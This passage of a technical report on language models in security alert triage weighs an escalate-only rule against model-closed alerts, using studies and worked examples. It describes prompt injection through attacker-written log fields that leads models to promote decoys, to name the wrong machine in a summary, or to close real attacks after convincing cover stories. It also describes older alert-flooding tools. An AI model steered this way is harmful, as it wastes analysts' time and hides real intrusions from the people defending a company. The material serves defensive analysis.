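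A deadline shows which alerts went unread but doesn't give analysts more time to read them. If 1,000 alerts arrive in a week and the analysts can open 700, 300 go unread however the queue is ordered. The SOC can hire more analysts, remove or narrow some rules, or let software close some of the alerts.

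## What can attackers gain by making the model raise alerts?

The escalate-only rule stops planted text from lowering an alert, but the text can still lead the model to raise one. Suppose that on the night of the 02:14 request, the attacker also sends the garden-tool company's web server 60 harmless requests, each with text suggesting that a break-in is under way. The text may lead the model to promote 60 minor alerts above the real one.

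Attackers can waste analysts' time and weaken their trust in the model by causing false promotions. Someone has to investigate each one. Enough of them can use up the analysts' shift, lead them to ignore whatever the model promotes, and push real alerts so far down the queue that nobody reaches them.

Seymour, who works at Salesforce, lists decoy investigations among the practical effects of text planted in logs. For a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, he catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that are still present when logs reach a company's SIEM, then tested whether text in each field reached the AI agents and changed their conclusions. He also lists denial of analysis. Under the escalate-only rule, the only harm from this is that the SOC loses an analysis that might have raised an alert's priority. The poster's abstract gives no success rates.

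Karanjai and colleagues also tested planted text meant to create false alarms. Their 83.4% average success rate covers all four attack aims, so it doesn't show how often this one succeeded.

Attackers may be able to raise alerts just by planting an obvious injection. In Canale's tests, most attempts to talk a model into closing a case led it to call the case malicious. But those cases were real attacks, so the results don't show how often an injection would make a model escalate a harmless request.

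### A summary that blames the wrong machine

A decoy can also lead an analyst to investigate the wrong address. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue planted instructions in three kinds of log and asked a different model to summarise each one. The summaries of the first two, a web server log and a remote-login log, gave a false address for the sender.

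The third test used the record of a failed Windows login from a machine called LEET. The consultant put his instructions in the user name and domain fields, and the model's summary named a different machine, PAYROLL, with a different address. The summary also included advice to check whether anyone should be using the administrator account from that workstation. An analyst following this advice would examine PAYROLL while the attack continued elsewhere.

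The Windows log had plenty of room for the text. It kept all 120 characters that the consultant typed into each field, although the documentation suggested a limit of 20 for a user name. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

LevelBlue shows only one run of each test and does not name the models, so the tests prove that this can happen but not how often. The escalate-only gate would not have helped, because the planted text did not change the alert's severity. A SOC can avoid the problem by having ordinary code copy machine names and addresses from the log record to the analyst's screen, and by rejecting any summary that names a machine not in the record. This check would have caught PAYROLL, unless the attacker had also put the name in a field that the code searches.

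### The flooding tools of 2001

Attackers could overwhelm analysts with false alarms long before SOCs had language models. Krebs (2001), in *Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported that the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center had warned about software that could disable an intrusion detection system by flooding it. Such a system compares network traffic with detection rules.

Giovanni, who wrote the flooding tool Stick, described it in *Fun with Packets* as an attack on the human processes behind intrusion detection. Stick read the public rules of Snort, an open-source detector, and generated packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that matched them. Snort usually judged each packet by itself, so one packet with the right contents raised an alert even if it belonged to no real connection. Stick could set off more than 450 alarms from forged addresses within two seconds.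 Giovanni pointed out that organisations hire just enough people for a normal load, so they would have no way to pick a real attack out of 60,000 alarms.

These tools took little effort to write. In *Sneeze v 1.0 released*, Bailey (2001) announced a similar generator that he and a colleague had written on a Friday because they wanted something easier to control for testing.

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a tool that could trigger almost all of Snort's rules. They expected competent administrators to recognise a Stick-style flood of alerts, and worried more about a few well-chosen false alarms, which could make one organisation appear to be attacking another or discredit the detector's logs as evidence. An attacker could also repeat a suspicious but harmless activity until the administrator dismissed it as a false positive, and then use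 the same activity in a real attack.

Snort's developers responded by checking whether a packet belonged to a real connection. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange three messages before sending any data. A sender with a forged address normally never sees the reply, so it can't complete this exchange. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) measured the effect of this check in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, using forged packets for 949 Snort rules. Every forgery raised the intended alert when connection tracking was off. Turning it on stopped the alerts for all 739 TCP rules, but the other 210 rules still fired because they covered UDP and ICMP, which have no such exchange.

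The fix was still in place when Roesch (2004), the creator of Snort, wrote in *Snort signature packet generator* that most of the TCP rules now depended on the state of the connection. He advised anyone who wanted to trigger Snort with forged packets to use only UDP and ICMP. Earlier, in *Patch for stick*, Roesch (2001) had said he believed that a commercial rival had only stopped its sensor from being overwhelmed, without adding checks on connections. A sensor changed in that way keeps running during the flood but still passes the alerts on to the analysts.

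Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues (2005) report in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* that commercial vendors usually kept their signatures secret to prevent both evasion and flooding. Secrecy protects a language model less, because an attacker can guess what an alarming log line looks like without having seen any rule.

Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer also found that a false match could hide a real one. The version of Snort they tested reported only the first rule that a packet matched. When they added 13 characters to a working exploit and sent it from a fixed port, Snort reported the attack as a less serious activity. A SOC could recreate this fault by merging the model's finding with a detection rule's alert and keeping only one.

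Attackers can flood a SOC without involving its model. Anyone can send the garden-tool company a thousand requests containing a Log4j lookup, and the detection rule will rate every one high. The model also lets attackers turn minor events into critical alerts, each with a convincing explanation.

### How far a real alert can fall

The damage to the queue has a simple upper limit. Suppose that analysts work through alerts in order of severity, and settle ties by something the model can't change, such as time of arrival. A real alert starts at position r. The model then promotes P alerts and adds F findings that enter the queue as new alerts. The real alert's new position is at most

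r + P + F.

A real alert at position r has r − 1 alerts ahead of it. The model can't lower it, so another alert can get past it only if the model promotes or creates that other alert. Promotions can move at most P alerts past it, and new findings can add at most F. In the worst case, r − 1 + P + F alerts are ahead of the real one, which puts it at position r + P + F. The actual drop is often smaller, because promoting an alert that was already ahead makes no difference. The bound counts only the model's changes, so new alerts from detection rules can push the real one down further.

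For example, suppose that on Tuesday the garden-tool company's analysts have time to open 100 alerts, and the 02:14 alert is twelfth in the queue. Text in the attacker's harmless requests leads the model to promote 60 low-severity alerts to critical and to open 40 new ones. The real alert can then fall to position

12 + 60 + 40 = 112,

and nobody opens it that day. It is still open, at its original severity.

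An alert's position matters a lot when analysts read only the top of the list. In Canale's simulation, tuned detection rules found 60% of the attacks, but a team that opened only the ten highest-scored files each day would have found about 25%. The simulated company faced about 35 attacks a day in these tests, so ten files could hardly have covered them all. A real company with fewer attacks would probably lose fewer detections by reading only ten files.

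### Capping promotions and findings

A SOC can turn the bound into a guarantee by limiting P and F. If the gate accepts at most 10 promotions and 5 new findings a day, the 02:14 alert can fall no lower than position 27. In general, if analysts open N alerts a day and the caps are p and f, the model can't push any alert out of the day's work as long as its original position is at most

N − p − f.

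Here that covers the first 85 positions. It doesn't matter how many texts the attacker writes or how gullible the model is.

However, the guarantee limits the number of alerts, not the time analysts need to investigate them. Suppose that an ordinary alert takes 5 minutes, so that 100 alerts fill a working day of 500 minutes, while a well-made decoy takes 30. The 15 decoys take 450 minutes and the 11 ordinary alerts ahead of the real one take 55, so the analysts need 505 minutes to reach position 27. The real alert therefore waits until Wednesday even though the cap has held. One remedy is to give every promoted alert a 5-minute first look and start longer investigations only after the analysts have been through the day's high and critical alerts. They would then reach the 02:14 alert after 130 minutes, but a genuine promotion would also wait longer for a full investigation.

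Caps reduce the model's value, and an attacker can exploit this. If the decoys arrive at midnight and use up the day's promotions, the gate will not raise the 02:14 alert to critical, even if the model finds the outgoing connection. The alert stays at high, where the detection rule put it. Blocking a finding can do more harm, because if no detection rule fired on that activity, the finding may be the SOC's only record of the attack. A real intrusion that spreads to 50 machines could also exhaust the cap within minutes, when promotions would help most.

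The gate should keep promotions that exceed the cap in an overflow list and send the shift leader a single notice that the cap is full. Dividing the cap among the day's shifts also helps, because an attacker then has to fill it again in each shift. The right size depends on how many useful promotions the model makes on an ordinary day, which a SOC can measure by running the model for a few weeks without letting it change the queue.

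### A separate queue

The SOC can also put the model's new findings in a separate queue and give that queue a fixed amount of time each day, such as one hour. F is then zero in the main queue. An attacker who floods the second queue can hide the model's genuine findings there, but can't displace an alert that a detection rule raised. But analysts may neglect the second queue, especially after a few bad days.

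Promotions are harder to separate because they concern alerts already in the main queue. A simple compromise is to place alerts that a detection rule rated critical ahead of those that the model promoted to critical. False promotions then can't displace the rule-rated critical alerts, but they can still displace an alert rated high, such as the one from 02:14.

### Asking for evidence

Giovanni concluded from Stick that a detector must validate an alarm by looking for the events that should come before and after a real attack. A gate can apply this to promotions by requiring the model to cite the log events behind each one. Canale made his models cite the identifiers of the events they relied on. Software can check such identifiers against the actual records and automatically reject any promotion that cites a nonexistent event.

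This removes invented evidence but not planted evidence, since the attacker's text sits in a real log record. OWASP's *Log Forging* describes how an outsider may even be able to insert entire false entries, and implicate somebody else, if an application writes unfiltered input to its log. The cited event should therefore come from a log the sender can't write to, just as Snort came to require a completed connection. For the 02:14 request, the firewall's record of the web server contacting an outside address would qualify, but another line from the web server's own log would not. However, some real attacks leave traces in only one log, and the model could not promote those.

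Mandal explains that the model in Aurva's product must choose one of seven labels, from expected behaviour to malicious intent, and that code checks the two strongest against the rest of the reply. "Malicious intent" requires a sequence of events or an attacker-like signal. "Purpose drift", which means that an application is doing something other than its job, requires an assessment of the application's purpose that reports a mismatch and has at least three supporting signals. The source of that assessment must also be available. If a later account of the incident fails its own checks, the software hides it from analysts but keeps the errors so that the team can count how often each check fails.

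These checks test the form of a reply, and Mandal says they can't establish whether it is true. An attacker who steers the model can still influence which permitted label it chooses, and three signals may all come from the same sender. Mandal publishes no figures on how many false labels the checks prevent. He also says the first step cuts off the list of signals in busy periods, so some never reach the model. An attacker who can generate enough signals might crowd out the important ones.

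*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) suggests that the software connecting and scoring events should read attacker-written text only as salted hashes, or scrambled codes. The software could still tell that two requests carried the same user agent, but the wording couldn't affect the score. The analyst's report would show the original text, because hiding it would suppress evidence. The proposal is untested, and it can't cover the language model, which has to read the Log4j lookup to recognise the attack.

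### When a false alarm is no longer the safer mistake

The escalate-only rule rests on a judgement that a false alarm does less harm than a wrongly closed alert. Much of the difference is that the SOC can learn from a false alarm. An analyst who opens a false promotion finds the planted text in the record, marks the promotion as wrong, and can search for other requests from the same sender. The attacker has revealed a method and an interest in the company. A wrongly closed alert leaves no such trail, and the error may never be counted.

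That advantage disappears if analysts can't get through the queue. *CORTEX* cites the breach of the retailer Target as an example of an organisation overwhelmed by noise despite alerts from its security vendor. An alert at position 112 is still visible, but an analyst may not read it until the next day, which gives the attacker a day to act. A SOC that measures only false promotions will miss these delays, so it should also count the rule-based alerts that went unread on days with many promotions.

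Analysts can keep distrusting the model after a flood of false alerts ends. Mandal expects users to lose trust in the product the first time they investigate a false "malicious" incident, and to mute the feature after the second. Once analysts ignore the alerts the model promotes, they miss its correct warnings too. An attacker may consider that worth a week of decoys, particularly since the decoys need not be traceable to the address used in the later attack.

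The asymmetry can reverse when an alert triggers automatic action. Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment*, an entry in a database of AI weaknesses, describes planted text that makes incident-response agents isolate machines or take similar steps too readily. The affected models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the garden-tool company's software disconnects any machine with a critical alert, an attacker could use a false promotion to take the online shop offline without breaking in.

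Such mistakes also happen without an attacker. When Canale let software act on the model's verdicts, 2 of the software's 16 containment actions a day hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. The SOC can avoid adding to this risk if it bases automatic action only on the detection rule's severity and requires a person's approval after a promotion. Approval takes time. In Canale's simulation, the automatic system contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. However, human review contained 32 attacks, compared with 17 for the automatic system, but required 76 reviews a day instead of 6.

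## How much work does the rule leave for analysts?

The escalate-only rule leaves at least as many alerts open as before the SOC bought a model. How much this matters depends on how many alerts arrive, how many the analysts already leave unread, and the order in which they read the rest.

### Alerts that nobody reads

Most published figures come from companies that sell products to help SOCs with too many alerts. Vectra AI (2026), which sells attack-detection tools, surveyed 1,450 practitioners and security leaders. *Why Cyber Resilience is Lagging in the AI Era* (Kimbrel, 2026) reports that respondents spend 2.5 hours a day on triage and can deal with just over a third of their daily alerts. Techzine gives the exact numbers.

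Three other companies that sell AI for SOCs have published comparable figures. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents Prophet Security's survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. *One Missed Threat Per Week* (The Hacker News, 2026) promotes a report by Intezer, which analysed 25 million alerts from its customers.

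| Source | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI | 2,992, down from 3,832 a year earlier | 63% |
| Crogl | 4,330 | 63% |
| Kohgadai | Median about 100, mean nearly 1,000 | Median 22%, mean 28% |
| The Hacker News, on Intezer | About 1,230 (450,000 a year) | About 60% |

The gap between Prophet Security's median and mean shows that a few very large SOCs can raise the average a lot. A typical SOC may therefore receive far fewer than 3,000 alerts a day. But even in Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to be important, for example because customer data was at risk.

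SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) estimates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. TandemTrace sponsored the paper, and its product is the paper's example. The paper also cites the 2025 SANS survey for the claim that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, but *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) gives no such figure. Crowley describes a typical SOC as having about ten full-time staff, who do much more than triage.

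### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

A low base rate makes most alarms false even when a rule is good, as the garden-tool company's alerts showed. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* calculates how low the false alarm rate has to be for a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

If a detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, it produces two real alarms and about one false one, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it instead raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms and the same two real ones, so only 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, if the detector catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, 58% of its alarms are still real.

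Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. If 2% of alarms were real, he expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off. Burglars have long exploited this loss of trust, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

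### One day with 3,000 alerts

Suppose a large insurer's detection rules raise 3,000 alerts a day, and six of them come from six separate attacks. A first look at an alert takes five minutes, so opening all 3,000 would take 250 hours. The analysts have a combined 100 hours a day, so they can open 1,200 alerts, or 40%. For simplicity, assume that an analyst who opens an attack alert always recognises it.

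The analysts read alerts in order of severity, and the six attack alerts are at positions 60, 200, 400, 700, 1,500 and 2,200. This order scores 0.72 on the measure Uetz and colleagues used, the same as their average for ranking by severity. Without a model, the analysts find the first four attacks and never reach the other two.

The insurer then buys a model that correctly classifies 90% of the harmless alerts as benign, but also classifies the attack alerts at positions 700 and 1,500 as benign. These rates are close to Gemini 4's when Canale let it close any alert. If the insurer lets the model close alerts, 303 stay open, 4 of them from attacks. The analysts read them all in about 25 hours and have 75 hours left for other work. They find four attacks but miss the two whose alerts the model closed.

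Under the escalate-only rule, the same model moves those 303 alerts to the top of the queue, and the other 2,697 follow in their old order. After reading the promoted alerts, the analysts have time for 897 more. The alert that began at position 700 falls to about 1,000 at most, so they find it too, but they do not reach the one that began at position 1,500.

The result changes with the number of analyst hours:

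| Analyst hours a day | Attacks found, no model | Attacks found, model closes alerts | Attacks found, escalate-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 100 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 250 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With 40 hours of analyst time, the escalate-only rule finds no more attacks than letting the model close alerts, because the two alerts that the model misjudged stay open but nobody reads them. With 100 hours, the rule finds one more attack a day but requires 75 more hours of reading. With 250 hours, it finds two more a day and requires about 225 more hours.

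The rule's benefit also depends on the order of the queue. If the model promotes nothing, the insurer finds the same four attacks in 100 hours as it did without a model. Ordinary promotions can push back a real alert, just as an attacker's decoys can. If the model failed to promote an attack alert at position 1,100, 303 promotions drawn evenly from the queue would push it to about 1,290, and nobody would open it that day.

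Axelsson's argument also applies to the promotions. Only 4 of the 303 promoted alerts (1.3%) are real, which is below the level at which he expected people to stop caring. For half of the promoted alerts to be real, the model could promote only 4 of the 2,994 harmless ones.

Some models are almost that selective. In ALERT-BENCH, the Direct-Prompt method escalated about one in a thousand harmless alerts, but it dismissed 40% of the attack alerts. Such a model would be dangerous if it could close alerts, but it could be quite useful under the escalate-only rule. Analysts would have reason to trust its few escalations, and the attack alerts it missed would barely move in the queue.

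### What happens when the model adds its own findings

So far, the model has only reordered alerts that rules had already raised. It may also open alerts of its own. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, give the arithmetic for combining detectors when an alarm from any one of them is enough. If detector i catches a share dᵢ of attacks, and the detectors' misses are independent, the share that all of them miss is

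(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ).

If detector i raises a false alarm on a share fᵢ of harmless events, and those errors are also independent, the share of harmless events that set off at least one detector is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

The combined false alarm rate of several detectors is nearly the sum of their individual rates when those rates are small. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, one detector caught 61.6% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. Three detectors together caught 95.2%, but their combined false alarm rate was 14.3%.

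Suppose the insurer faces eight attacks a day and its rules detect six of them. If the model finds half of the attacks the rules miss, one more attack is detected each day, and the share missed falls from 25% to 12.5%. The insurer also logs about three million events a day. If the model wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000, it adds 300 false findings a day to the queue, and analysts need 25 hours to read them.

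The model may contribute less than this, because the two detectors are unlikely to miss attacks independently. An attack that leaves few traces is hard for both rules and models to detect. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they use invented detectors with convenient statistical properties.

In their simulation, the share of attacks detected also fell from 97.1% to 88.5% as analysts went from reviewing 12% of the alerts to reviewing all of them. This seems to count against leaving alerts to people, but the simulation assumed that software dealt successfully with every attack nobody reviewed, while analysts recognised only 90% of the attacks they reviewed.

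In a SOC without such software, an alert has no effect unless an analyst reads it. If the same analysts read a random 40% of the alerts, they would find about 35% of the attacks, and if they read every alert, they would still find 88.5%. More review always helps in such a SOC, although analysts' mistakes limit how much.

### Work that the model can save without closing anything

A model can collect information that an analyst would otherwise search for, such as a server's role or an address's owner. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts who investigated simulated alerts with and without Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation platform. With the platform, they worked 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate.

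Working SOCs report smaller savings. In Prophet Security's survey, an investigation took about 75 minutes on average, and teams that used AI said it had cut the time by about a third. That would save about 25 minutes per alert, but the figure is self-reported and comes from a company that sells such a tool.

If the insurer's model cut the first look by a third, from five minutes to 3 minutes and 20 seconds, analysts could cover 1,800 alerts in 100 hours instead of 1,200. They would then reach the attack alert at position 1,500 and find all six attacks, without the model closing any alerts. But the published savings come from full investigations, and a five-minute look may include much less of the searching that a model can take over.

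A model can also find attacks by promoting alerts whose severity is rated too low. In the insurer's case, promotion leads analysts to the attack at position 2,200, which they would not have reached without a model.

In Intezer's figures, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents came from alerts labelled low-severity or informational (Schonberg, 2026, *Alert fatigue is costing you*). Schonberg estimates that an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year would have about 50 such incidents, or one a week. The Hacker News presents a similar number, 54, as 1% of the 450,000 alerts, but 1% of those would be 4,500. The estimate makes sense only as about 1% of some 5,000 confirmed incidents a year.

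If the insurer's six daily attacks followed this pattern, only about one every 17 days would start as a low-severity alert, so promotion would catch few attacks. The example therefore makes the model look more useful than it would be under this pattern.

Schonberg also reports that 1.9% of the low-severity and informational alerts from endpoints (laptops, servers and similar machines) were real incidents. This is a share of alerts, so it is not comparable with the 1% figure, which is a share of incidents. It is nearly ten times the share of real attacks in the insurer's whole queue, which suggests that a SOC may find many more attacks by having a model read its low-severity alerts. However, Intezer's own product judged which alerts were real, and with a stated accuracy of 98%, it could have made as many mistakes as the number of incidents it counted.

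Intezer followed up 82,000 alerts in the same dataset by scanning the machines' memory. It found 2,600 active infections, 51% of which the security software had already marked as dealt with. The escalate-only rule allows a model to correct such premature closures by opening a new alert.

### A trial of skipping the emails that the model calls harmless

The best evidence on how much work analysts save by skipping "benign" verdicts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the company's own AI agent, which classifies suspicious emails that employees have reported. Under what Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol, the agent resolves the emails it classifies as benign, and analysts review only those it classifies as malicious.

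He recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each of them 25 emails to classify. He divided them at random into three groups:

- The control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group of 56 saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, along with its verdicts and reasons.
- The "blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, but not its verdicts, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

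The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts and attached plausible explanations to see how analysts would respond to mistakes. In the agent's order, each analyst's first five emails were four malicious ones and a harmless one labeled malicious. The other 20 were 19 harmless emails and a malicious one labeled harmless. Bono told the aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were right 80% of the time and its harmless verdicts 95% of the time. Analysts earned more for speed and accuracy, and a malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one.

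All the analysts classified all 25 emails, so no group worked under the resolve-benign protocol. Bono calculated what would have happened if the aware group had read only the first five and accepted the agent's verdict on the rest. He also adjusted the results to the share of malicious emails in the original set. The number of emails to read in the last two columns follows from his assumptions.

| | Control group | Resolve-benign, agent always right | Resolve-benign, agent with 80% precision and recall |
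|---|---|---|---|
| Emails an analyst reads, of 93 | 93 | 11 | 11 |
| Malicious emails found per minute, compared with control | 1 | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| Share of "malicious" judgements that were right | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall over malicious emails | 79% | 88% | 70% |

The protocol shortened the queue by 88%, and Bono attributes 78–87% of the productivity gain to the shorter queue, depending on the scenario. The agent's verdicts and explanations account for the rest. When analysts had the verdicts but still read the whole queue, they took about as long as the control group. A SOC that only displays a model's verdict beside each alert may therefore save little time.

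The trial cannot rule out a substantial loss of protection, although Bono concludes that the productivity gains come without one. With the imperfect agent, recall was 70%, compared with 79% in the control group. After he adjusted for the analysts' experience, the difference was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the loss could be much larger than the 3 points Bono had suggested as an example of an acceptable difference.

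When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. Analysts did not trust its "malicious" verdicts as much, and the two groups performed about equally well on those emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

To Bono, this supports the resolve-benign protocol, because analysts tend to agree with the agent's harmless verdicts anyway. But the aware group still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless, and the protocol would catch none of them. Bono's figures make it possible to estimate recall for an agent that itself catches 80% of attacks:

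- If analysts read only what the agent flags, recall is 0.8 × 88%, or about 70%.
- If they read everything and see all the verdicts, it is 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54%, or about 81%.
- If they read everything but see only the "malicious" verdicts, it could reach 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 83%, or about 87%.

Bono did not test the last arrangement, and the 83% comes from analysts who saw no verdicts. Still, the estimate supports the strict display, in which an escalate-only SOC hides the model's verdict that an alert is harmless until the analyst has judged the alert.

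Attacks were more common in the trial than in ordinary triage. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, compared with 0.2% of the insurer's alerts. When attacks are rarer, analysts save more work by skipping harmless items, but they may also give less attention to each item they read.

### Which alarms do analysts find hard?

The amount of work also depends on how difficult each alert is. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from their own SOC in Europe. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was real and explain why. They had 30 minutes in total, about five per case, and their usual tools, which did not include AI.

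They made the right decision in 60 of 72 answers, or 83%, but only 22 answers also included a correct explanation. The cases varied a lot:

| Case | Real attack? | Right decision, of 12 | Also a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | No | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' outgoing connections | No | 11 | 1 |
| Machine contacting an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | No | 9 | 2 |
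| Repeated traffic from an unstable Wi-Fi connection | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Yes | 10 | 4 |

The scan was easy because analysts needed only one fact, that the company's asset database listed the sender as the scanner. Alarms were harder when the clues were scattered across several log fields, there were too many records, or harmless activity looked like an attack. The connectivity checks, for example, came with more than 31,000 events. Judging the developers' traffic required knowledge of the business that the alert did not contain, so most analysts guessed correctly but could not say why.

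Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database. Moosmann and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was how the tools organised and presented the data. A model can gather and arrange those facts without the authority to close alerts. This would probably help most with cases where the facts are scattered and least with those that depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

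The study also shows that analysts can open an alert and still misjudge it. On the two real attacks, they gave the right answer 19 times out of 24, or 79%, which happens to match the recall of Bono's control group. If the insurer's analysts did equally well, they would recognise about four of the five attacks they open under the escalate-only rule. A dozen people and six selected cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the analysts could not consult each other as they normally would. Still, two very different tests suggest that hurried analysts miss about one attack in five.

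### The saving that the rule forbids

Many SOCs buy a model because they have too many alerts, but the escalate-only rule prevents it from removing any, even when most are noise. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) examined about 73,000 alerts that AI tools had set off at Intezer's customers, often because a programmer's coding agent had opened a command shell or read stored passwords. The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. She classed 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as unsafe practices and 0.02% as real attacks.

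Intezer's software automatically suppressed 81.7% of these alerts and sent 5.4% to an analyst. Under the escalate-only rule, all the suppressed alerts would stay open. At five minutes each, analysts would need about 5,000 hours to read them, and might find a few of the roughly 15 real attacks in the whole set. They could instead spend those hours proactively searching for attackers, which 38% of respondents in Prophet Security's survey said had uncovered malicious activity that their detection tools missed.

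The escalate-only rule could reduce detection if it leaves a SOC with more alerts than its analysts can investigate. In the same survey, 40% of respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. When a SOC turns off a detection rule, nobody examines the activity it would have caught. A model allowed to close those alerts would at least read them first and leave some open.

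Defenders of the rule can reply that it does not require anyone to read every alert. The insurer's analysts could read the 303 promoted alerts in 25 hours, stop, and spend the other 75 hours searching for attackers. They would find the same four attacks in the queue as if the model closed alerts. The other 2,697 alerts would stay open and marked unread, so the SOC could sample them or return to one when a related alert appeared. The rule adds a lot of work mainly when a contract or policy requires a person to close every alert.

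This reply weakens if analysts always stop after the promoted alerts. The model's decision not to promote an alert then has nearly the same effect as closing it, and an attacker who prevents a promotion can expect the alert to go unread. To get any protection from the rule, the insurer has to spend some time on alerts that the model did not promote. Analysts would take about 52 hours to reach the attack alert from position 700 if the promotions were spread evenly through the queue. That is a lot of time to spend catching one more attack, though it may be acceptable if the attack could shut down the company.

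Fishbein first recommends fixing the rules that produce the most noise. If the insurer removed 1,000 harmless alerts a day by narrowing a few rules, its analysts could read 60% of the queue instead of 40%, and the model would need no authority to close alerts. A person would review each change, but the narrower rules might miss some attacks, as exclusions often do. Tuning also takes engineers' time, and some SOCs will still have far more alerts than they can read. If those SOCs don't let a model close some alerts, those alerts will often go unread.

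## Can a model be allowed to close some alerts safely?

A SOC that cannot read its whole queue can let a model close alerts in part of it, with limits on when the model may do so. Several such limits reduce the number of lost attacks. The most effective one in published tests bars the model from closing the most suspicious alerts, but even this arrangement lost attacks on new data.

### Closing only when the model is confident

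The simplest limit is a confidence threshold. In Canale's first test, where a stated confidence of 0.7 was enough to close an alert, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite lost 17 of the 39 detected attacks. Canale then required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score, calculated by fixed code, below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks but raised false positives from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

The limit looks better if one counts alerts, because it kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that flash-lite had closed.

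A threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. One way to measure this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Flash-lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18, so by this measure flash-lite's confidence was no more useful than always saying 50%.

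The limit also made deception harder but didn't prevent it, because a good cover story can raise the model's confidence as well as change its verdict. Canale's adaptive attacker got flash-lite to close 30% of the targeted cases within eight tries, down from 56%. Against Gemini 4, the attacker's success rate within four tries fell from 17% to 8%. One cover story that passed the limit described an insider's emergency access as automated regression testing under a maintenance ticket.

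The confidence threshold has no effect for some models. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts from his simulator. Every training example had a confidence of 0.9, so the model output 0.9 with every answer and always met the threshold. He recommends calculating confidence separately instead of taking it from the model's text, but he did not try this.

CrowdStrike's software had used the probability that the model assigned to its final label. But CrowdStrike explains that once a model has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability is almost always close to certainty, whether or not the conclusion is right. Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike therefore trained a second model to estimate whether each verdict was correct. An untrained model given the same job could not pick out any alerts at the precision they required. Even with the trained model, precision soon fell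 well below the target.

### Training a model to close alerts

Training can also make a model too willing to close. After teaching Qwen3-4B from labelled examples, Canale continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for each. The main part of the reward was as follows:

| | Close the alert | Send it to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | +1 | 0 |
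| Attack alert | −1 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of coming from an attack, closing it earns on average (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing pays better whenever

1 − 2p > 0.5p, which means p < 0.4.

A model that put the chance of an attack at 35% would therefore do best by closing the alert, which no SOC would want.

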